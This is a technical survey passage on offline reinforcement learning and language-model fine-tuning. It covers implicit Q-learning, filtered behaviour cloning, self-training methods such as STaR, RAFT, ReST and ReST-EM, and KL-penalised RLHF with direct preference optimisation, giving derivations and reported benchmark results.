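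Learning from stored data is harder when the action space is much larger. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained programs on 1.4 million human games of StarCraft II, which offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. None of the methods based on Q-functions, including CRR, outperformed plain imitation. The successful programs first estimated the value function of the human players' policy and then used it to improve on that policy. AWR also estimates the value of the policy that produced the data, a step that AWAC had replaced to learn faster.

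### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) restores the full protection without giving up the Q-function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced it. The problem is to estimate the value of the best action in a state without evaluating actions that the data lack. IQL does this by fitting V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

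loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here 1(u < 0) is one if u is negative and zero otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the loss is symmetric and V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, which raises V. In the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5, 1.17 at τ = 0.9 and 1.86 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 2, the reward of the best recorded answer.

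IQL then trains Q(s,a) towards the reward plus V of the next state, without sampling any actions. This doesn't produce a policy, so IQL finishes by fitting one with AWR's weighted regression, using weights of exp((Q − V)/η) and again only recorded actions.

*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still builds on IQL with this final step. It calls choosing τ a key challenge, since the best value depends on the task and the dataset and can't be tested in trials offline.

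### Keeping or discarding actions

Filtered behaviour cloning is the simplest version of this approach. *BAIL* (2019) selects the actions to imitate by fitting an "upper envelope", a curve that lies above nearly all the returns in the data and estimates the best possible return from each state. It keeps an action if its return is at least a chosen fraction of the envelope, then trains the policy by ordinary imitation. Selecting actions by their difference from the envelope worked about equally well.

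CRR has a yes-or-no version too. It keeps an action if its Q-value is higher than the average for actions sampled from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues compared both versions with plain imitation on the same datasets:

| Task | Plain imitation | Yes-or-no weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 860 | 664 |
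| Walker, standing | 386 | 881 | 797 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 453 | 577 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 412 | 586 |
| Humanoid, running down a corridor | 220 | 484 | 918 |
| Rodent, timing two taps | 325 | 615 | 543 |

The filter tended to perform better on easy tasks, where a policy can learn from a few good examples and bad ones mostly hinder learning. Exponential weights never remove a bad action completely, so many bad actions can outweigh a few good ones, as in PoWER.

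The filter did worse than exponential weights on the humanoid tasks, probably because it discarded too much data. It kept only 10–12% of the actions in the running data, and a stricter version that kept 2–5% scored 226, worse than plain imitation. These tasks are hard, but their datasets contain a fair amount of good behaviour, and exponential weights let the policy learn from more of it. On four robot-arm tasks, the filter and exponential weights did about equally well.

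Grigsby and Qi chose the filter because it has no temperature to tune. They tested it on data made up mostly of failures. The hardest mixture contained 100,000 expert samples, 350,000 from reasonably good policies, and 6.5 million poor ones. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, plain imitation scored 69 and the filter scored 502. When they kept only the 6.5 million poor samples, the filter still scored 467 by combining the few good decisions that weak policies had made.

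The filter's main weakness on such data is that it discards too many actions. The Q-function often gave more than half of them a negative advantage, and sometimes 90%, so each update relied on a handful of samples. Grigsby and Qi therefore sampled actions with high advantages more often when training the policy, while still training the Q-function on the whole dataset. This raised the score on the hardest mixture from 502 to 828. The uneven sampling also in effect restores graded weights, because an action that appears twice as often in the batches counts twice as much.

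This sampling can cause overfitting when the data are already good. On a reaching task with only strong demonstrations, the average score fell from 451 to 137, though results varied widely between runs.

A filter is also only as reliable as its estimates of the advantage. Many of these estimates are so close to zero that noise determines whether the filter keeps an action. When Grigsby and Qi tested the filter on a version of the mountain car problem, it worked even when random actions outnumbered expert ones by nine to one. It failed when they replaced the random actions with deliberately bad ones, probably because so many similar examples caused the Q-function to overestimate the value of those actions.

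## Training language models on their own best answers

Filtered behaviour cloning usually starts from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, but a language model can generate its own training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also called self-training, researchers sample several answers to each prompt from the model, discard the poor ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

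The loop suits language models better than it suited robots. Kober and Peters's arm needed a human demonstration to get close to a catch, whereas a pretrained language model already answers many questions correctly some of the time. Each attempt takes a robot several seconds and wears its joints slightly, while a model can answer the same prompt 64 times from exactly the same starting point. In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known result or run tests on it. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, for which developers already have the code.

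### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Early attempts to train language models to reason in steps needed people to write out thousands of examples. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. It put the examples in the prompt to show GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, how to write out its reasoning before answering. The model wrote one solution per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. *STaR* kept the solutions with correct final answers, without checking the reasoning. It then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on those solutions, used the fine-tuned model to answer the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

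This loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because questions it fails add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalisation. For each failed question, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. If the model then reached the answer, they removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided.

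EM helps explain why hints work. The target distribution for a question is the model's own distribution over solutions, restricted to those that end in the right answer. Sampling solutions and discarding those with wrong answers draws from this target, but it fails when correct solutions are too rare to turn up. Giving the model the right answer as a hint lets it draw directly from roughly the same target. The match is approximate because a model that knows the answer may write reasoning it would never have produced otherwise, and STaR has no importance weights to correct for this.

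On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints made little difference. When adding numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. Hints let it learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it had to master each length before making progress on the next.

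A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, especially on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, but this produced more answers that were right by luck and consistently worse models. The starting model also has to be good enough, and GPT-2 was too weak to improve itself even at addition.

### Keeping the answer that scores highest

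Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so the filter has to be a reward model trained on human preferences. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled K answers to each prompt from the latest model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. Each new version started again from the base model. Meta used only this method up to the fourth version, and after that followed it with PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers, a form of distillation, which transfers one model's abilities to another through its outputs.

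The third version trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. The replay buffer in AWR similarly keeps the policy close to a mixture of earlier policies.

Meta's own reward models scored the third version of Llama 2, before any PPO, above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety. These scores may be biased, since similar reward models had selected the training answers. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge.

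Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared best-of-K selection with PPO in *RAFT*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained on preferred answers. In each round, they took 2,048 prompts, sampled up to 32 answers to each and fine-tuned the latest model on the best ones. With 32 samples per prompt, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. People preferred RAFT's answer on 66 of 100 prompts and PPO's on 14. RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 to 32 against a version of PPO with a weaker penalty for departing from the original model.

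The comparison favours RAFT in one respect, because Dong and colleagues updated the whole model with RAFT but trained only a small set of added parameters with PPO. They did this to save memory, since PPO needs four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network. RAFT loads one model at a time, so any machine that can fine-tune a model can also run RAFT on it.

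Picking the best of K answers also reweights π_old. In the three-answer example, with K = 4, the best answer appears at least once in 34% of batches, and the new probabilities are 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The mean reward rises from 0.50 to 1.21, and the policy moves by 0.52 nats. Exponential weighting reaches a mean reward of about 1.26 for the same distance, which is only slightly more. A larger K has the same effect as a lower temperature, but rescaling or shifting the rewards changes nothing because only their ranking matters. Dong and colleagues show that the possible gain from one round grows no faster than the square root of log K, which is why they run many rounds with a moderate K.

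### A rising threshold

RAFT and Llama 2 keep one of the K answers to each prompt, even if all of them are poor. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) instead kept every answer that scored above a fixed threshold, so a hard prompt could contribute no examples and an easy one could contribute many. They worked on machine translation at Google DeepMind, starting with a model trained on human translations.

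ReST has two nested loops. In the outer loop, Grow, the latest policy writes many translations of each sentence, and ReST adds them to the human translations and scores them all. In the inner loop, Improve, ReST fine-tunes the policy on the translations, human or generated, that score above a threshold. Sampling takes the most compute, so ReST runs several Improve steps on the same data, raising the threshold from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step starts from the previous model and uses a lower learning rate, because the remaining dataset is smaller and easier to overfit.

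In the three-answer problem, filtering again at a reward threshold of 1 changes nothing, but raising the threshold to 2 removes the middle answer. A series of filters with rising thresholds can therefore separate good answers from the best, which a single filter cannot do.

On a German–English benchmark, ReST raised the average reward from 70.9 out of 100 after supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step, reached 71.6. PPO's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

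Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated ReST highest with one Grow step, although a second raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its original behaviour, so later rounds increasingly fit the reward model's errors.

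The ReST paper also tested other objectives in the Improve step, including a version of V-MPO. Plain imitation of the filtered translations earned the highest reward, though the V-MPO version did well with human raters. Unlike PoWER's filter, which could favour lucky outcomes, ReST's thresholds do not, because the only randomness in translation comes from the tokens the model samples.

### ReST-EM as reward-weighted regression

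Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems with checkable answers and derived the result, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation. Let O = 1 mean that an answer succeeds, with a probability proportional to f(r(x,y)), where f never decreases and is never negative. As in MPO, any distribution q over answers gives a lower bound:

log p(O=1|x) ≥ E_q[ log p(O=1|x,y) ] − KL(q‖π)

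With the policy held at π_old, the E-step gives

q(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · f(r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Only the KL term contains π, so the M-step is again a weighted maximum likelihood fit, which maximises Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x).

Now let the reward be one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, with f(r) = r. Z(x) is then the old model's success rate on the problem. Wrong answers get zero probability, and the probability of each right answer is divided by Z(x). If the model solved a problem 20% of the time, each of its correct solutions becomes five times as probable. In practice, each step of RWR becomes something very simple:

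| Reward-weighted regression | ReST-EM |
|---|---|
| Sample actions from π_old | Sample 32 solutions per mathematics problem, or 64 per programming problem, from the latest model |
| Weight each sample by its reward | Keep correct solutions and discard the others |
| Fit the policy by weighted maximum likelihood | Fine-tune the base model on the kept solutions |

Singh and colleagues use the name RWR only for exponential weights, f(r) = exp(r). With rewards of one and zero and a temperature η, exponential weighting gives a right answer exp(1/η) times the weight of a wrong one. That ratio is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 0.1. As η approaches zero, exponential weighting approaches the filter, which gives wrong answers no weight.

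The training objective omits Z(x), as it did in AWR, so a problem that the model solves in 30 of 32 attempts contributes 30 examples, while one that it solves once contributes one. This is still a valid EM update, but it improves the average success rate over all problems. The version with Z(x) improves the average logarithm of the success rates, which gives hard problems more influence. Singh and colleagues reduced the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

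An exact M-step would need only one round, because a model that matched q perfectly would always solve every training problem it had solved even once. Later rounds can help because the fit is imperfect and because the model generalises. After training, it solves some problems for the first time, and these solutions become new data.

### Mathematics, code and human solutions

Singh and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, which has 7,500 competition math problems for training, and on the introductory part of APPS, which has 2,342 programming problems. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 6 percentage points on both datasets, and slightly more for the larger model.

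On MATH, the larger model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so new samples from an improved model helped more than extra samples from the original. But the differences are small and may be partly due to chance. In a related test, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000. Singh and colleagues thought this might reflect variation between fine-tuning runs, but repeating the experiment to measure that variation would have been too expensive.

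On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. A second round lowered accuracy on new problems while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

Training on the model's own solutions worked substantially better than training on human ones. The first comparison was uneven, because the datasets typically had one human solution per problem and the model could generate up to ten. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved and compared training on one human solution per problem with training on one generated solution per problem. The generated solutions still gave better results.

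They suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn because they resemble what it would write anyway. In terms of weighted regression, the samples already have a fair probability under the policy, so fitting them does not require a large change to the policy. But the solutions need not come from the same model. The smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from human ones. When trained on several of the larger model's solutions per problem, it also did better than when trained on its own.

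The larger model's majority vote over 64 answers to each MATH problem also improved, from 44.0% correct to 48.8%. STaR's hints worked less well here, because in early tests they led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

### Starting again or continuing

The five methods also differ in the model they fine-tune in each round:

| Method | Samples per prompt | What it keeps | Model it fine-tunes |
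|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, and another with a hint after a failure | Solutions with the correct final answer | The original |
| Llama 2 | K | The answer with the highest reward | The base model |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | The answer with the highest reward | The latest |
| ReST | Many | All answers above a rising threshold | The latest |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to ten correct solutions | The base model |

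In exact EM, the starting point of the M-step would make no difference, because the step always reaches the same maximum. Fine-tuning stops well before that, so the result stays close to where it started. Restarting from the original model in each round therefore partly replaces the limit on policy change that REPS and MPO impose. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the latest model and found that the two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. RAFT can also limit change by subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that have become much more probable than under the initial model. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the reward, and hardly affected fluency or variety.

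### What imitating success optimises

The EM derivation shows that the update helps but not how much. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked this out for any task in which a rollout either succeeds or fails. Imitating the actions in successful rollouts is RWR with the expected return as the weight, so it multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, where Q and V are now probabilities of success. Russo proved that this update is also the solution to a trust-region problem, like those of REPS and TRPO: it gives the largest expected advantage within a limited distance of π_old. The distance here is the χ² divergence,

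χ²(π_new‖π_old) = Σ π_old(a) · ( π_new(a)/π_old(a) − 1 )²

which makes it very costly to raise the probability of a rare action. Nobody has to choose the limit, because the data determine it. In each state, it is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions divided by the square of their mean.

Russo also showed that this variance ratio equals both the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, which measures how far the policy moves, and the new policy's expected advantage divided by V. If three possible answers succeed with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, and the update raises the overall success rate from 0.25 to 0.70, the gain of 0.45 is 1.8 times the old rate, V. The χ² divergence and the variance ratio are also 1.8.

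An exact update therefore never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, the policy has hardly changed. Russo's example is a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Developers can detect this failure with little computation by comparing the probabilities that the models before and after the update assign to the training samples. If those probabilities are nearly the same, the update has barely improved the model.

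Russo left open whether repeated rounds reach the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that they do, with one restriction: the result is the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy already takes. For a one-step problem, they also found how many rounds are enough to come within δ of the best reward:

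log( (1 − D) / (D·δ) ) / log E

D is the initial probability of the best action, and E is its reward divided by the second-best action's reward. In the three-answer example, D is 0.1 and E is 2. The formula guarantees a success rate within 0.01 of the best after ten rounds, and an exact calculation shows that eight are enough. Russo's two actions are much harder to separate, and the better one takes 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

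Štrupl and colleagues had already proved that the same update, which they called RWR, converges, but Brun and Sun also allow rewards of zero and actions that the first policy never takes. The new bounds limit the total number of rounds from the start, whereas the geometric rate of Štrupl and colleagues applies only after an unknown number of rounds. For tasks with many steps and discounted rewards, the new bound is much weaker, growing as a power of 1/δ that can be very large. It is an upper limit, so typical problems may need far fewer rounds.

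Brun and Sun assume finitely many states and actions, exact values of Q and V, and a policy that can represent any distribution. Fine-tuning a language model meets only the first assumption, and only if answers have a maximum length. Sampling also makes their restriction stricter, because an answer that never appears among the 32 or 64 samples gets no weight, even though the model usually gives every possible answer some probability.

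### Where filtered sampling is used now

Russo describes filtered sampling as a core component of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, and cites the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 as evidence. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from its best recent chat model and used the one the reward model scored highest as fine-tuning data. Sometimes Meta instead sampled from a version that was especially good at one skill, so the process also combined the strengths of several models.

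Much of the training to improve reasoning has since moved to policy-gradient methods. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatic checkers as a standard approach, most often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with below-average rewards get a negative weight, which the weighted refit does not allow. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they have no effect on the update.

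Recent systems often combine filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. According to Russo, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, uses filtered fine-tuning to stabilise its reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models for weather reporting whose first training stage can be filtered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in that order. The filter accepts only correct answers for which the model used the right tool. It keeps at most two solutions per question, preferring those with fewer errors and then shorter ones. The 27-billion-parameter model passed the checks for correctness and tool use in 55.0% of its attempts and the 4-billion-parameter model in 31.7%, so the weaker model supplies less training data even though it has more to learn.

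*ReST-RL* (2025) still uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, and the model then writes new endings to them. It trains the model on these endings with a version of GRPO instead of by imitation. In programming tests, this method did better than ordinary GRPO.

Chaudhry tested whether filtered fine-tuning could replace GRPO when both used the same prompts and checker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to filter and transform a range of integers, then compute a result such as their sum. On two sets of 100 prompts, each method had 19,200 sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of filtered fine-tuning and used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it. GRPO still scored 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points higher on new problems.

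On a third set, which contained only prompts that the model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8%. One round of filtered fine-tuning reached 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%. Most of GRPO's gain in this comparison came from hard problems, which were rare in the filtered data. In the set with mixed difficulty, hard prompts made up a third of the total but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers.

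Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty did not solve the problem in Chaudhry's experiment. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which describes a model for physical tasks, recommends that filtered fine-tuning keep mainly the examples the model gets right only some of the time, to save computation and prevent the model's outputs from narrowing too early. In Chaudhry's experiment, accuracy was 2.7 points lower with such a selection than with the full mixed set, but this difference is too close to the measurement noise to show that selection does harm.

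Repeating the loop for three rounds, each with answers from the latest model, helped more, reaching 70.1% and closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. GRPO drew new samples 300 times and also learned from wrong answers, and either difference could help explain the remaining gap. Chaudhry cites work by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues in which filtered fine-tuning on samples from the current policy came close to GRPO, which suggests that fresh samples account for a good part of the gap. All of Chaudhry's results come from one artificial task and one small model, with three runs per method.

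## The KL penalty in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Filtered fine-tuning holds a model near its starting point only indirectly, by restarting from the original model or stopping early. RLHF does it with an explicit term in the objective. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their PPO program maximised

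r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score and π_ref (their ρ) is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the second term equals β · KL(π‖π_ref), so the policy pays β units of reward for every nat it moves.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the answers varied and the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

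They took the idea from *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which had borrowed it from control theory. Jaques and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then improved its melodies with rewards based on rules of music theory. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to overlong repetitions, and training with the penalty cut this to almost zero. A network trained on the rules alone produced notes that were no more likely under the original network than random ones. Listeners clearly preferred the penalised networks' melodies to the original's.

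### The same exponential weights

To find the best policy under the penalty, define the exponentially weighted reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Song and colleagues' formula for the I-projection, applied to this target and rearranged, gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which has the same formula as in REPS and MPO, with β as the temperature η and π_ref in place of π_old.

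In the three-answer example, with the old policy as the reference and β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.06 and a KL penalty of 0.30. The difference is about 0.77, which is log Z. A policy that always gave the best answer would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30.

Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to test how close PPO came to the optimum on a task where they knew the true reward. They estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from π_ref by sampling many continuations from π_ref and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, PPO still earned well below the optimal reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

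### Setting β by hand

In REPS and MPO, the practitioner chooses ε and the program solves for η. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues chose β directly, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so they first normalised the rewards so that the original model's answers had a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 1.

Even then, runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from π_ref. For the style tasks, they therefore set a target distance of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, and let the program adjust β during training. It changed β by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far from π_ref and lowering it when the policy was too close. This target resembles ε, except that it applies to the total distance from the original model rather than to a single update.

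Solving for β from samples, as REPS does for η, would be impractical at KL divergences this large. A divergence of 6 nats is like keeping one sample in 400, and 10 nats is like keeping one in 22,000. One batch of rollouts can be enough for a typical REPS update, but reaching 10 nats in a single weighted refit would take an enormous number of answers from the original model. PPO covers the distance in many small steps, drawing new samples along the way.

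### Bayesian inference and distribution matching

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. A language model that always produces the same text is useless for most purposes, however good the text is.

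"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" reads the exponential formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample from. On this view, fine-tuning can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the model approximates it badly. The paper credits RLHF's success to matching a target distribution, because models collapse when trained only to maximise reward, and methods that match a target without reinforcement learning work well.

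Korbak and colleagues concede that this view gives little guidance on how to choose β. They write that it also does not yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from π_ref. The exponential formula does give such a curve in the simple case where the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The weighting then raises the mean reward by s²/β and moves the policy s²/(2β²) nats from π_ref, so the gain is s·√(2·KL). But this result describes the optimal policy for each β, whereas the experiments measured the path that training takes.

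The method they cite as matching without reinforcement learning comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. A developer specifies averages that the model's texts should have, for example that all of them concern sports and half mention a woman. The target is the distribution closest to the original model, in KL divergence, that has these averages. It again has exponential weights:

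p(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp( Σ λ_i φ_i(x) )

Each φ_i measures one feature of a text, and the λ_i are numbers that the program solves for. The program samples texts from the original model, weights them and adjusts the λ_i until the weighted average of each feature matches its target. If 20% of the original texts mention a woman and the target is 50%, λ is log 4, so each of those texts counts four times as much as the others. A KL-penalised reward of 1 for mentioning a woman would give the same result at β = 0.72, but someone would have to find that value. Khalifa and colleagues derive the sharpness of the weights from a stated goal, as REPS derives it from ε. When every condition must hold for all texts, the weights become one or zero and the target is the same as in filtered fine-tuning.

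They then fit the language model to p by weighted maximum likelihood, using importance weights to correct for the distribution the samples came from. As the model improves, it becomes the source of samples, but p stays fixed.

This fit minimises KL(p‖π), while the RLHF objective minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π‖π*), as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They also brought the baseline from policy gradients into distribution matching. They subtracted the normalising constant Z from each weight, which makes the weight negative for texts that the model produces more often than the target does. The average gradient stays the same, but the model met its constraints better and learned from fewer samples. Negative weights would ruin a refit that ran to its maximum on one batch,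 but here the program recomputes them at every step, and the push against a text weakens as the text becomes rarer.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a family of divergences. None was best for every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often did much better than KL(p‖π).

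### Solving for the reward instead of the policy

The usual way to train a reward model already relies on comparisons. People find it hard to give consistent numerical scores, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in early experiments, so they choose between answers instead. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l as

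P(y_w preferred) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A difference of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of preferring the better answer. RLHF fits r to the recorded choices and then trains a policy on r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages by reading the exponential formula backwards. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

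r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so in the difference between two answers to the same prompt it cancels:

P(y_w preferred) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward model and draws no samples during training.

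In the three-answer example with β = 1, the logarithms of π*/π_ref are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 0.77, so log Z cancels in the differences between them. Rafailov and colleagues proved that using these logarithms as rewards loses no generality, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

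### What DPO gains and what it needs

AWR and ReST-EM dropped Z(x) from their weights and accepted that some states or prompts would count for more than others. DPO removes it exactly. It also learns from bad answers, which a weighted refit can only ignore. Each gradient step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a strength of

β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ), where r̂ = β log( π / π_ref )

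The factor σ is 0.88 when the model's implied reward is 2 higher for the rejected answer, and 0.12 when it is 2 higher for the preferred one. A simpler method that pushed the two answers apart without this factor made the model degenerate into meaningless text.

However, DPO needs pairs of answers. It cannot use a single answer with a score, because Z(x) would stay in the equation. A pair also determines only the ratio between the probabilities of its two answers. If nobody compared the third answer in the example with the others, the loss would not determine its probability.

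The tie to π_ref is also weaker than the derivation suggests. If people compare each pair only once, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two answers widens, so a flexible enough model could drift without limit at any β, even though *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) places a variant called IPO in the same framework, but IPO uses a squared error to target a fixed gap.

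Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from π_ref, even when PPO received the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so this result is evidence of how well each one approaches it in practice. On Reddit summaries, DPO's output beat the human-written summary in 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone, which is filtered imitation, barely improved the model. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters.

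### Which direction DPO fits

RLHF and DPO have the same target policy, π*, but a language model may be unable to represent it exactly. In that case, the direction of the KL divergence affects which policy the model learns. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) argues that DPO minimises KL(π*‖π), the M-projection used in weighted regression, whereas RLHF minimises KL(π‖π*), the I-projection.

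Their proof covers a generalised DPO that samples many answers per prompt and uses a reward model's scores instead of a person's choice. As the number of answers grows, its gradient approaches that of KL(π*‖π). Ordinary DPO uses two answers and one definite choice, so the proof does not fully establish how it behaves. Their method, EXO, compares the same two distributions over the sampled answers but reverses their order in the KL divergence.

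In their tests on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared each method's output with the summary that people had preferred in the dataset:

| Trained on | Method | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | 30.5% |
| Pairs | EXO | 55.0% |
| Reward model | Generalised DPO | 41.0% |
| Reward model | PPO | 52.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 64.0% |

The comparison with a reward model is better evidence on the effect of KL direction, because with pairs EXO also replaces each definite choice with a slightly uncertain one. This gives the gap between the two answers a finite target and may explain some of EXO's large lead over DPO. In the film-review test, generalised DPO improved when the number of answers per prompt rose to four but got worse at eight, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its KL direction. They used the same hyperparameters for DPO and EXO in the main comparison. Their low score for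 DPO also seems inconsistent with Rafailov and colleagues' result on the same task, though the models and the summaries used for comparison were different.

### Fixed and moving references

Robotics and RLHF use the same formula but apply it to different policies. REPS and MPO reweight the latest policy each round, so n updates at η = 1 have the same effect as one at η = 1/n. RLHF always reweights the same π_ref, so β fixes how strongly the optimal policy favours high-reward responses, however long training continues.

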